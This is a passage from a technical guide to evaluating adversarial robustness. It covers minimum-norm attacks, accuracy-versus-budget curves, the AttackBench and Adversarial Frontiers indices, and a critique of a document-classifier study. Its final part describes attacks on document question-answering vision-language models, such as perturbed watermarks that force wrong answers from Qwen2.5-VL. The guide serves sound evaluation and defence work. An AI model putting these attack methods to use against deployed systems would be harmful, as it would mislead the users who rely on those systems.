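Robustness results should also include the clean accuracy of an undefended network with the same architecture. Where *VanillaBench* could match the architecture exactly, robust models had lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones, by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 under L∞, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

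"We used PGD with default settings" is too vague, because the defaults differ between libraries. In recent versions, Foolbox's L∞ attack takes 40 steps of ε/30 from a random start, while torchattacks takes ten steps of 2/255. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox takes 100 steps from the original image, with a default ε of 0.3, which is nearly ten times the usual limit for CIFAR-10 on a 0 to 1 scale.

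Libraries also count successes differently. In the 50-image tutorial, the classifier misclassified four images before any attack. Foolbox's PGD then reported success on 21 of the 50, or 42%, including those four. On the 46 correctly classified images, its success rate was 37% (17 images). AutoAttack skips images that are already misclassified and reported 19 successes out of 46 for its first attack and one out of 27 for its second. It also prints the largest change to any pixel value and the range of the attacked pixels, so an evaluator can check whether the attack stayed within ε.

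## Smallest-perturbation attacks and accuracy-versus-budget curves

A robust accuracy of 50% at 8/255 gives little idea of the accuracy at 4/255 or 12/255. An evaluator can repeat the attack at each of those limits, or use a smallest-perturbation attack (usually called "minimum-norm" in papers), which looks for the smallest change to each image that causes an error. The sizes of these changes give the robust accuracy for every ε at once.

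### From distances to a curve

For an image x with correct label y, the attack tries to solve

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p\quad\text{with}\quad f(g(x+\delta))\ne y\ \text{ and }\ 0\le x+\delta\le 1 .$$

Let dᵢ be the size of the smallest successful change that the attack finds for image i. It is zero if the classifier gets the unaltered image wrong, and infinite if the attack never succeeds. Robust accuracy at ε is then the share of images with a distance above ε:

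$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac1N\,\#\{i: d_i>\varepsilon\}.$$

Suppose an L∞ attack finds distances of 0, 3, 6, 9 and 20 brightness levels for five images, A to E.

| ε, in levels | Images still correct | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to just under 3 | B, C, D, E | 80% |
| 3 to just under 6 | C, D, E | 60% |
| 6 to just under 9 | D, E | 40% |
| 9 to just under 20 | E | 20% |
| 20 or more | none | 0% |

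These figures form a staircase when plotted against ε, starting at clean accuracy and dropping by one image at each distance. With thousands of images, the staircase looks like a smooth curve. Each point on it is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy at that ε.

The area under the curve equals the average distance, which is 7.6 levels here, because each image adds a strip one-fifth high and dᵢ long. Image E alone accounts for more than half of the area. Another common summary is the median distance, the ε at which half the images fail, which is 6 levels in this example.

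### Adjusting the limit during the attack

Finding the smallest change that fools a classifier is harder than finding any such change within a fixed ε. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) explain in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that an attack can enforce a size limit by projection, but no simple projection leads to the nearest misclassified image.

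The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) gets around this by running projected gradient descent inside a limit that it keeps adjusting. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, designed it for L0, L1, L2 and L∞. It tracks the margin m, the correct label's logit minus the highest of the others, and changes ε before each step according to what has happened so far:

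- **No error found yet:** ε becomes the current distance plus m divided by the size of the margin's gradient. This is where the label would change if the classifier were linear. For an L∞ attack, the gradient's size is its L1 norm.
- **The current image causes an error:** ε shrinks by a factor of 1 − γ, and further if necessary so that it doesn't exceed the best distance so far.
- **An earlier image caused an error but the current one doesn't:** ε grows by a factor of 1 + γ.

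The attack then takes a gradient step that lowers the margin, projects the result to within the new ε of the original image, and clips it to the valid pixel range. Both γ and the step size decrease during the run, so ε stabilizes.

For the linear classifier used earlier, the first estimate is exactly the distance to the boundary, about 0.086, but on a deep network it is only a guess. *HO-FMN* (2024), which tunes the attack's settings, instead starts with an infinite ε so that the limit doesn't restrict the first steps.

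The next table uses an invented image for which the smallest change that causes an error is 5.95 levels. For simplicity, we assume that the attack finds an error whenever the limit allows one.

| ε, in levels | Label | Next change to ε |
|---|---|---|
| 8.00 | wrong | shrink by 10% |
| 7.20 | wrong | shrink by 10% |
| 6.48 | wrong | shrink by 10% |
| 5.83 | correct | grow by 5% |
| 6.12 | wrong | shrink by 2% |
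| 6.00 | wrong | continue with smaller changes |

Pintor and colleagues tested FMN on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 1,000 queries per run. FMN often came within 10% of its final distance after 10 to 30 queries, but needed 631 for one MNIST network under L1. They also compared it with PGD on two undefended ImageNet networks. At an L2 limit of 0.15, FMN fooled a ResNet-18 on 65.8% of images, while PGD fooled it on 61.7%. The L∞ limit was 0.0004, about a tenth of a brightness level, so saving the attacked images as ordinary 8-bit files would have erased every change.

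FMN is less convincing on robust networks under L∞. On a well-known adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the median distance it found was 0.032, slightly above 8/255, so about half the images were still classified correctly at 8/255. The best evaluation at the time had left 44.0% correct. This gap is larger than the sampling margin of about 3 points for 1,000 images, so FMN probably missed some errors, unless the two evaluations used different copies of the network.

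### Penalising the size of the change

An older approach combines size and misclassification in one quantity. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used it to break defensive distillation, a defence that had seemed to reduce attack success from 95% to 0.5%. In its untargeted form, their L2 attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\,\max\Big(z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i,\;0\Big).$$

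The second term is positive while the predicted label is correct and zero once it is wrong. The constant c sets the weight on causing an error relative to keeping the change small.

Suppose a one-pixel classifier has a margin of 0.3 − 2δ when the pixel changes by δ. The attack minimises δ² + c(0.3 − 2δ) until the margin reaches zero at δ = 0.15. For c below 0.15, the minimum is at δ = c, so with c = 0.05 the attack stops at δ = 0.05, where the margin is still 0.2 and the label is correct. At c = 0.15, it just reaches the boundary. A larger c gives the same answer here, but on a real network it makes the first steps move quickly in whatever direction most easily causes an error, and the final change is often larger than necessary.

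The attack searches for the smallest c that works, rerunning the optimisation for each value it tries. Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of up to 10,000 steps when they compared loss functions. To keep pixels valid, they wrote each altered value as ½(tanh w + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and let the attack change w freely.

The right c differs greatly from image to image. On MNIST, Rony and colleagues found values of c from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a 65,536-fold range. Their attack, DDN, avoids c by adjusting the distance limit ε instead, and FMN later extended the idea to other norms. DDN always moves the image to a distance of ε from the original, then multiplies ε by 0.95 after a success and by 1.05 after a failure. The table compares the two attacks on ordinary networks.

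| Dataset | Carlini–Wagner: gradients per image | Mean L2 distance | DDN: gradients per image | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 54,007 | 1.40 | 100 | 1.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36,009 | 0.154 | 100 | 0.150 |
| ImageNet | 21,309 | 0.469 | 100 | 0.383 |

For 1,000 ImageNet images, the running time fell from over 35 hours to under ten minutes. The averages include only successful attacks, but DDN failed on 0.4% of the ImageNet images and on none of the others.

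Rony and colleagues also calculated accuracy at several limits from the same runs, using the smallest distance that any of three attacks found. A CIFAR-10 network trained with DDN scored 67.6% at an L2 limit of 0.5 and 39.9% at 1.0. An earlier adversarially trained network scored 56.1% and 24.4% at the same limits.

### Curves against ε and against attack strength

Dong and colleagues made accuracy-versus-budget curves the main result of their benchmark, which covered 15 attacks and 16 defences, with eight defences on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet. For attacks that need a fixed ε, they used a binary search on each image to find the smallest ε at which the attack succeeded. This works well only if an attack that succeeds at one ε also succeeds at larger ones, and an attack with poor gradients may not.

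They paired each accuracy-versus-budget curve with a second curve that held ε fixed and plotted accuracy against attack strength, measured in steps or queries. Two defences can both end at zero robust accuracy even though one takes 10 steps to break and the other takes 100. The difference matters to black-box attackers, who may have to pay for queries or risk detection. For white-box attacks, the curve mainly shows whether the attack has converged.

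The ranking of defences changed along both kinds of curve. Under white-box attacks on CIFAR-10, TRADES scored higher than standard adversarial training at ε = 0.05 but lower at ε = 0.15. Most readers could ignore that reversal, because ε = 0.15 is 38 brightness levels, nearly five times the usual limit.

The benchmark's summary figures contain a more relevant example, this time under BIM:

| CIFAR-10 defence | Clean accuracy | ε at which half the images fail | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
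|---|---|---|---|
| Training with provable guarantees | 66.3% | 0.016 (4.1 levels) | 34.3% |
| Random noise inside the network | 86.1% | 0.018 (4.6 levels) | 23.5% |

Between about 4.1 and 4.6 levels, more than half the images survive with the noisy network and fewer than half with the other. At 8 levels, the noisy network trails by almost 11 points. The curves cross between 4/255 and 8/255, so either defence could look better depending on which common value of ε a paper used. BIM took only 20 steps in these tests, so a longer attack might move the crossing.

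### AttackBench and the best distance per image

A curve is only as reliable as the attack used to produce it, so AttackBench, the benchmark from *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compares attacks by their curves. The main paper, *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet models. Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. The software kept the best altered image from the whole run, even if the attack would have returned a worse one.

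For each image, the benchmark takes the smallest distance that any attack in the pool found. These distances form the attack frontier, the lowest curve that the pool can produce. Let ε₀ be the point where the frontier reaches zero, A_a the area under attack a's curve up to ε₀, and A\* the area under the frontier. The Attack Optimality Index (AOI) is

$$\mathrm{AOI}=\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-A_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-A_*}.$$

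The product ρ(0)ε₀, where ρ(0) is clean accuracy, is the area that would remain under the curve if the attack never succeeded within ε₀. An attack that always fails scores 0, and one that matches the frontier everywhere scores 1. Cinà and colleagues called this index "local optimality" and printed ρ(ε₀) where they meant ρ(0). They ranked attacks by the index's average over models.

Suppose a second attack is run on the five images from the first example:

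| Image | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| E | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Area up to 16 levels | 6.8 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| AOI | 97% | 87% | 100% |

With a clean accuracy of 80%, ρ(0)ε₀ is 12.8, so Attack 1 scores 6.0/6.2. Its result on image E does not lower this score, because the area is only measured up to 16 levels. The score would be the same if the attack had failed on E completely.

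Targeted Auto-PGD, a fixed-ε attack combined with a search over ε, was the best attack under L∞ on both datasets. Its average AOI was 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. FMN was in the top five under L∞ on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. DDN was the best attack under L2 on both datasets. No attack reached 100%, so a combination of attacks would have done better than any single one.

An attack's score could vary widely between libraries. Auto-PGD's AOI under L1 on CIFAR-10 was 90.9% with the original code and about 26% with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The toolbox made five random starts by default instead of one, so it ran out of passes before trying smaller limits. Under L∞ on ImageNet, another library's version scored 97% and the original 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues point to a different default loss, but the two versions performed about equally on CIFAR-10, so there may be another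 cause.

### *Adversarial Frontiers*: combining attacks within a query budget

In July 2026, *Adversarial Frontiers* extended this work, which had ranked single attacks, to combinations of attacks and to ranking defences. It covers 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models, with 1,000 images per model and all four norms.

The pool contains seven smallest-perturbation attacks, including FMN, DDN and a new version of Auto-PGD that adjusts ε much as FMN does. Beyond its basic run, an attack can target each of the nine most likely wrong labels or, in most cases, start from five random points. Each run has up to 500 steps, or 1,000 passes. The researchers saved the distances every ten passes, so they could calculate the score of any combination without rerunning the attacks.

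They chose the combinations with a greedy procedure on 17 of the 30 models:

1. Start with no attacks.
2. Consider every way of giving one run more passes, in multiples of 100 and up to 1,000.
3. Divide the resulting gain in average AOI by the number of added passes, and make the change with the highest ratio.
4. Repeat until the query budget runs out or nothing improves the average.

If 200 passes of one attack would add 4 points and 1,000 passes of another would add 10, the procedure picks the first because it gains twice as much per pass. It can add a random restart only if the basic run is already in the combination. The researchers saved the result at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. Under L∞, the largest combination gives 7,500 passes to the new Auto-PGD, 3,500 to PDPGD and 1,000 to FMN.

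They then compared the combinations with AutoAttack on the other 13 models. The table shows the number of models on which the new attacks were at least as strong as AutoAttack. AutoAttack has no L0 version, so the table leaves out that norm.

| Norm | AOI, 4,000 passes | AOI, 12,000 passes | Accuracy at customary ε, 4,000 passes | Accuracy at customary ε, 12,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 8 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 2 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
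| L2 | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| L∞ | 9 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 4 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

At the usual L2 perturbation limits, the largest combination lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack. On one ImageNet model, it left 15.5% of images correctly classified, compared with 20.3% for AutoAttack. Even the smallest combination left only 16.8%.

Under L∞, AutoAttack remained better at the customary ε by 0.2 points on average and needed at most 6,691 passes per image. Under L1, it needed at most 3,682, and a combination of attacks using 4,000 passes matched it on only two models. However, AutoAttack produces a score at only one perturbation limit, while the combination produces an accuracy-versus-budget curve.

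### Ranking defences by area

To compare defences, *Adversarial Frontiers* reverses the idea of the attack frontier. For each image, it takes the largest distance that any model achieved against the strongest combination of attacks. These distances form the defence frontier, the curve of an imaginary model that is as good as the best real one on every image. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) of a model f is

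$$\mathrm{DOI}(f)=\frac{\text{area under the curve of }f}{\text{area under the defence frontier}} .$$

In a simple example, model 1 has distances of 0, 3, 5, 9 and 16 levels on five images, and model 2 has 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Area equals average distance, so the areas are 6.6 and 6.0. The larger distance for each image is 2, 4, 6, 9 and 16, which averages 7.4. Dividing each area by 7.4 gives DOIs of 89% and 81%. Model 2 is more accurate at an ε of 3 levels (80% versus 60%), and model 1 is more accurate at 8 levels (40% versus 20%). Model 1 has the higher DOI mainly because one image withstands a change of almost 16 levels.

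The rankings depended heavily on the norm. The table gives the DOI ranks of five of the 20 CIFAR-10 models, with the paper's labels.

| Model | Trained against | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | L∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C8 | L1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C9 | L1, L2 and L∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| C11 | L2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C16 | L0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

C6 would rank first on a leaderboard that covers only L∞, but it is among the weaker models under the other three norms. On ImageNet, the ranks were more consistent, with the same three models near the top under every norm.

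The number of passes hardly affected the ranking, which was identical at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes in six of the eight combinations of dataset and norm. 4,000 passes are therefore probably enough for a first comparison. The paper suggests rejecting a new defence if its curve after 4,000 passes lies below an established one's after 12,000, since further attacks can only lower the new curve. This is a sensible way to save computation, but the established curve is also an upper bound, and an attack outside the pool might lower it by more than it lowers the new one.

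### How much the order changes with ε

*Adversarial Frontiers* argues that model rankings at a single ε are unstable. It ran AutoAttack at ten values of ε and found that 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five ranks under L2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under L∞.

Those counts overstate the practical problem. Floor and ceiling effects hide real differences between models at the largest and smallest limits, and where scores are close, a few images out of 1,000 can move a model several places in the ranking. A more useful test is whether a model that leads clearly at the usual ε falls behind at other plausible limits. The paper plots two pairs that swap places beyond the usual ε, and describes the ImageNet pair as the only such case observed under L∞. The third row below comes from comparing the paper's tables.

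| Models | Norm and customary ε | Robust accuracy | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| C9 and C19 | L2, 0.5 | 58.9% and 70.3% | 60.4% and 59.5% |
| I1 and I3 | L∞, 4/255 | 45.3% and 54.1% | 74.1% and 75.0% |
| C6 and C4 | L∞, 8/255 | 66.7% and 67.9% | 87.7% and 83.8% |

The first pair best shows why curves are useful. C19 leads by more than 11 points at the customary limit, but C9 is so much more accurate under larger changes that the area under its curve is larger. In the third pair, C6 is slightly less accurate at 8/255 but has a clearly larger area, so it must be ahead at other limits, most likely larger ones. That suggests a second L∞ crossing that the paper does not mention, although C6's deficit of 12 images in 1,000 at 8/255 could be chance.

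Under L∞, the accuracy-versus-budget curves of strong adversarially trained models therefore don't seem to cross often. Crossings seem more common under L2 or between very different defences, as in the benchmark by Dong and colleagues.

### What the indices depend on

Both indices are relative to a pool. Adding a stronger attack lowers the attack frontier, which can reduce the AOI of existing attacks. Adding a more robust model lowers every other model's DOI but can't change their order, because all the areas are divided by the same number. The DOI ranking is a ranking by average distance, which can change with a different set of attacks or images.

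AutoAttack is not in the pool, so an AOI of 100% would not mean that an attack had found every error AutoAttack can find. The comparison also needed a curve for AutoAttack, which works at one ε at a time, so the researchers ran it at ten values of ε per model and joined the results with straight lines. A straight line lies above a curve that is flattening out and below one that is getting steeper, so the estimated area could be too large or too small. Under L∞, many AOI differences were around 0.1 to 0.3 points, small enough for this error to matter. Under L2 they were mostly between 1 and 5 points, and direct measurements at the customary ε show differences in the same direction.

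Another weakness of the DOI is that its area extends to the largest distance that any model achieved on any image. A classifier therefore earns credit for resisting changes that are obvious to everyone, or large enough to alter what the picture shows, and those distances weigh most in the average. Stopping the area at the largest ε that the threat model allows would fix this, but it would require choosing an ε again.

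The pool is also limited to white-box gradient attacks. *Adversarial Frontiers* acknowledges that it can't properly evaluate defences that mask gradients or include steps with no useful gradient. AutoAttack at least includes Square Attack for such cases.

### What a single ε still does better

Others can refute an accuracy claim made at a fixed perturbation limit. If a developer reports 70% accuracy at 8/255, a valid attack that leaves 65% disproves it. Certified accuracy is also reported at a stated ε, with a proof for each image. A DOI of 88% is not a comparable claim about what an attacker can or can't do.

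A fixed limit is also easier to combine with post-processing. Smallest-perturbation attacks stop just past the decision boundary, where rounding or compression easily undoes them, while an attack with a fixed ε can use the rest of its perturbation budget to push the image further past it. When rounding undid an attack, Carlini and Wagner repaired the image by adjusting one pixel value at a time, which always worked in their tests. DDN instead rounds the image at every step. With a randomised classifier, the smallest distance may also reflect a single lucky draw. Scoring a fixed-ε image on fresh draws avoids this problem.

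To plot a curve for such a classifier, evaluators can run a strong fixed-ε attack at several limits, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. If the attack succeeds on an image at 4 levels but fails at 8, it should count as successful at both, because the larger limit also allows the smaller change.

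## A complete evaluation re-examined: document-image classifiers

Large companies use image classifiers to sort the identity cards, invoices and tax notices that customers send them. Fronteau and colleagues, who work at a data laboratory of the French bank Crédit Agricole, studied how easily an attacker could fool such a classifier and whether simple defences would help. Their 2023 study used attacks that were modest even then, but it covers every stage of an evaluation and reports enough figures for readers to compare the attacks.

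### Set-up and results

The pages come from RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories. According to *Multimodal Approaches for Visually-Rich Document Type Classification* (2026), they are single-channel grey images with a longest side of at most 1,000 pixels. Fronteau and colleagues shrank each page to 240×240 pixels and copied its grey values into three colour channels, because their networks take colour images. At that size, a line of 12-point type on a letter-sized page is less than four pixels high, so the networks probably rely mostly on layout. The attacks change the 240×240 image, so the results don't directly cover the case where someone uploads an altered full-size scan.

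They fine-tuned two convolutional networks, EfficientNetB0 and ResNet50. They tested three defences, separately and together: grey-scale conversion by plain averaging, JPEG compression and adversarial training.

Six of the nine attacks come from running three methods under both L∞ and L2: BIM, MIM and the one-step fast gradient method (FGM). BIM and MIM took 20 steps. Two more attacks use FGM and MIM images transferred from another network, and the last is the score-based attack SPSA. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 1,000 test pages, with ε = 0.02 under L∞ and ε = 2 under L2.

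| Network and defence | Clean | FGM L∞ | BIM L∞ | MIM L∞ | FGM L2 | BIM L2 | MIM L2 | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet, none | 90.8 | 18.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| EfficientNet, grey-scale | 90.8 | 26.2 | 76.9 | 16.8 | 75.2 | 88.7 | 74.8 | – |
| EfficientNet, JPEG | 86.8 | 17.6 | 78.8 | 6.7 | 54.4 | 65.0 | 49.3 | 79.1 |
| EfficientNet, adversarial training | 89.0 | 87.7 | 87.7 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 86.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
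| EfficientNet, all three | 89.3 | 88.1 | 87.9 | 87.9 | 87.4 | 86.6 | 86.6 | – |
| ResNet, none | 89.0 | 25.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 54.2 | 12.6 | 14.9 | 39.7 |
| ResNet, grey-scale | 89.0 | 26.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 56.4 | 15.0 | 17.4 | – |
| ResNet, JPEG | 86.1 | 34.2 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 60.8 | 41.4 | 36.6 | 47.9 |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.3 | 84.4 | 85.2 | 82.2 | 82.9 | 85.1 |
| ResNet, all three | 87.2 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 85.3 | 84.1 | 83.5 | – |

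The paper doesn't give a pixel scale. If pixels run from 0 to 1, an L∞ limit of 0.02 lets each value change by about five brightness levels, and an L2 limit of 2, spread evenly over all 172,800 values, lets each change by 1.2 levels.

### Twenty steps that did worse than one

Against the defended EfficientNet, the 20-step BIM attack caused fewer errors than the one-step FGM attack, though it should cause at least as many. With grey-scale conversion, BIM left 76.9% of pages correctly classified and FGM left 26.2%. With JPEG, the figures were 78.8% and 17.6%. The same reversal occurred under L2 with both defences. BIM was also weaker than attacks made without access to the target. FGM images made on the adversarially trained ResNet reduced the accuracy of EfficientNet with JPEG to 72.0%, while BIM with full access reduced it only to 78.8%.

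Fronteau and colleagues conclude that the two defences improve robustness inconsistently, but most of the inconsistency comes from the attacks. Each attack's score is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lowest score is the closest to the true value. At an L∞ limit of 0.02, EfficientNet's lowest score is 16.8% with grey-scale conversion and 6.7% with JPEG, while ResNet's are 0.4% and 3.2%. A joint score over all the attacks might be lower still, but the study scored each attack separately.

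Grey-scale conversion probably didn't cause BIM's failure. Averaging has an exact gradient, and in front of ResNet it changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points under any of the six gradient attacks. The researchers may have made the EfficientNet images without the defence and applied it afterwards. That would fit MIM's much better results, since they describe MIM as a version of BIM designed to transfer better. A badly chosen step size could also explain the pattern, as could noisy gradients, because MIM's momentum smooths out noise. The paper doesn't state the step size, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

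### What grey-scale conversion can gain

On pages that are already grey, averaging the three channels changes nothing, which is why clean accuracy stays at 90.8% and 89.0%. On an attacked page, it replaces the three changes to each pixel with their average. Write δ̄ for the perturbation that applies this average to all three channels. Then

$$g(x+\delta)=x+\bar\delta,\qquad \|\bar\delta\|_\infty\le\|\delta\|_\infty,\qquad \|\bar\delta\|_2\le\|\delta\|_2 .$$

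So x + δ̄ is also an allowed attack on the network without the conversion, and it produces the same label. An attacker who can make the network misclassify a page with the conversion can also do so without it, so adding the conversion can't lower true robust accuracy.

For EfficientNet at 0.02, the gain is between zero and 16.8 points, because MIM made the network misclassify every page without the defence and left 16.8% correctly classified with it. Some of that gain could be real. Fine-tuning used only grey pages and so didn't train the network to ignore faint colour tints, which may make it unusually sensitive to them. But ResNet gained at most 0.4 points, and BIM's failure is a reason to distrust the gradient attacks on EfficientNet with this defence. The apparent gain of 74.8 points under L2 is doubtful for the same reason.

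An evaluator could settle the matter by attacking the undefended network with the same change to all three channels of each pixel. The network would then receive the same image with or without the conversion, so both versions must get the same score, and any difference would reveal a bug.

If a company's software accepts only single-channel scans and copies the grey value into three channels, an attacker can't add colour. The grey-scale rows then describe the real attacker, while the undefended rows assume one who can add colour. In that case, the gain of up to 16.8 points comes from correcting the threat model rather than from a defence.

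### JPEG's cost with and without an attacker

Compression lowered EfficientNet's clean accuracy by 4.0 points and ResNet's by 2.9. The loss was larger under the transfer attacks at ε = 0.02. In these attacks, each network in the table classified images generated using the adversarially trained version of the other.

| Target and attack | No defence | JPEG | Difference | Difference without an attack | Remainder |
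|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet, FGM | 83.6% | 72.0% | 11.6 | 4.0 | 7.6 |
| EfficientNet, MIM | 83.9% | 73.3% | 10.6 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| ResNet, FGM | 80.8% | 73.8% | 7.0 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| ResNet, MIM | 81.7% | 78.1% | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.7 |

Fronteau and colleagues write that JPEG seems to make the networks more vulnerable to these attacks. That holds in all four rows, but compression alone accounts for a third to four-fifths of the difference. For ResNet under MIM, the remaining difference is only seven pages.

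JPEG compression may lower clean accuracy partly because the dataset stores its pages as TIFF files, so the networks were probably not fine-tuned on freshly compressed images. With all three defences together, EfficientNet's clean accuracy was 89.3%, and the four-point loss from JPEG disappeared. Adversarial training may have made the network less sensitive to small changes of any kind, including those from compression.

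The paper states neither the JPEG quality nor how the attacks got a gradient past JPEG's rounding. They can't have used the true gradient, which is zero almost everywhere, because MIM would then have left the images unchanged. So they either used a substitute gradient, as BPDA does, or were computed on the network without the compression. In either case, the low MIM figures are valid upper bounds if the images stayed within ε, though an attack known to account for JPEG might lower them further.

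### Which ε the scores belong to

The paper's text gives the SPSA results for ε = 0.10, but the caption of the table with the same numbers gives ε = 0.02. On a 0 to 1 pixel scale, these are about 26 and 5 levels out of 255. A 2022 poster by Fronteau, Paran and Shabou gives a third value, ε = 0.03, and reports that JPEG raised accuracy under SPSA by 76 points for EfficientNet and 3 for ResNet. The paper's figures give gains of 76.6 and 8.2 points.

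The poster also reports that BIM and MIM reduced the accuracy of both undefended networks to below 1% at an L2 limit of 1. In the paper, ResNet keeps 12.6% and 14.9% accuracy at a limit of 2. A larger limit can't make a classifier more robust, so the models, the attack settings or the pixel scale must have changed between the two.

The disagreement about SPSA matters most for the adversarially trained networks, which scored 88.0% and 85.1%. Those scores would be much more impressive at 26 levels than at 5. Even at 26 levels, the attack was small, with 20 steps of 40 random perturbations each. That is roughly 800 to 1,600 queries per page, while Dong and colleagues allowed up to 20,000.

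### How far to trust adversarial training

Adversarial training is the study's main positive result. In every epoch, the researchers used BIM to perturb each training page against the current network, then trained the network on the perturbed pages. Clean accuracy fell by less than two points. At an L∞ limit of 0.02, the lowest scores were 87.7% for EfficientNet and 84.3% for ResNet, compared with 0.0% and 0.3% without the defence.

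These networks pass the checks that the others failed. BIM and MIM did at least as well as FGM, and the white-box attacks caused more misclassifications than SPSA or the transferred images. But all the white-box attacks closely resemble the one used in training, and the paper mentions no random restarts, second loss function or test with unlimited ε. For EfficientNet, FGM, BIM and MIM all left accuracy at exactly 87.7%. Perhaps the attacks had found every page that could be misclassified within the budget, or perhaps the loss had become too flat to give them useful gradients, as it did in the ballot classifiers that Mahmood and colleagues tested.

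Much of the gain is probably real. Scanned pages are mostly close to black or white, so a network can learn to ignore changes of five levels without losing much information. *Delving into Adversarial Robustness on Document Tampering Localization* also reports that adversarial training helped models that locate forged regions in documents, against both white-box and black-box attacks. Still, 87.7% and 84.3% are upper bounds from weak attacks, and AutoAttack would be the obvious next test.

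Fronteau and colleagues suggest that adversarial training works far better on documents than on ordinary images, citing the benchmark by Dong and colleagues. Accuracy after adversarial training was much lower in that benchmark than on documents, but the benchmark's perturbation limit for CIFAR-10 was 8/255, or 0.031, and photographs have much subtler contrasts than scanned text. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the training method from the effects of the images and the perturbation limit.

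Adding grey-scale conversion and JPEG to adversarial training raised the lowest L∞ score by 0.2 points for EfficientNet and 0.8 for ResNet, or two and eight pages out of 1,000. Each score has a sampling margin of about ±2 points, so the study provides no good evidence that the combination helps.

### Errors in the test pages

The labels are also a problem. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes a two-year review in which annotators inspected all 400,000 pages and found errors in about 10.5% of the labels. Of the 40,000 test pages, 2,511 fit none of the 16 categories, 1,166 belong in a different one, and 640 fit more than one. A random sample of 1,000 test pages would contain about 108 such pages.

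Networks learn these mistakes. LayoutLMv3, which takes a page's text, layout and image as input, repeated the original wrong label on 75.8% of the 1,166 pages. Label errors can also distort attack results. Nearly a third of the pages labelled "letter" have label errors, and most of those that the reviewers could relabel are memos. If a network classifies one of these memos as a letter and the attack changes the prediction to "memo", the evaluation counts the attack as successful even though the new prediction is correct.

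Larson and Leach also found that 35.2% of test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. Their own ResNet-50 scored 90.9% on all test pages and 87.7% on those without a detected duplicate. Duplicates may especially inflate the scores of adversarially trained networks, because these networks have already been trained on attacked versions of almost the same pages. Nobody seems to have measured this effect.

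Lawyers stamped about 92% of the pages with identification codes during the tobacco litigation that produced the collection. A classifier given only features of these codes reached 69% accuracy. Painting over the codes lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 90.9% to 87.7%, and that of Donut, a larger document model, from 95.2% to 84.2%. Anyone with an image editor could make this edit without using gradients, but an L∞ limit of five levels rules it out because erasing black ink changes pixel values by nearly their full range.

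### Later attacks on documents

More recent work has moved toward visible changes and toward models that answer questions about a page. The closest successor is *Position-Aware Stamp-Like Adversarial Attack for Document Classification* (Dong, Kang, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), which attacks RVL-CDIP classifiers with patches that look like ordinary stamps.

In *Counterfeit Answers*, Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) handled the steps between the attacked page and the network much more carefully than the 2023 study did. They attacked Pix2Struct and Donut, two models that answer questions about invoices, and rebuilt each model's resizing and normalisation in differentiable form so that gradients could reach the original page. They rounded the page to whole brightness levels after every attack step, then saved it as a file and tested that file on a fresh, unmodified copy of the model. They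 forced one chosen answer on nearly 100% of pages for Pix2Struct at ε = 8 levels and just under 80% for Donut at ε = 32.

In *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, Han, Dang and colleagues (2026) changed only the strokes of a repeated "confidential" watermark, which covered about 8% of the page. Each change was the same in all three colour channels, so grey-scale conversion would not weaken it. On pages at their original size, the attack turned 96.81% of Qwen2.5-VL's correct answers wrong, compared with 4.01% for an ordinary watermark and 5.21% for random changes of similar size.

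They then tested resizing on 96 pages with 403 questions. The table shows attack success when the software shrinks pages to a maximum side length.

| Longest side | Qwen2.5-VL, one size | Qwen2.5-VL, several sizes | InternVL2.5, one size | InternVL2.5, several sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.62% | 85.98% | 72.02% | 69.25% |
| 1,920 pixels | 25.33% | 40.90% | 67.40% | 67.68% |
| 1,600 pixels | 19.63% | 22.81% | 62.91% | 66.48% |
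| 1,280 pixels | 16.58% | 32.89% | 48.89% | 63.89% |

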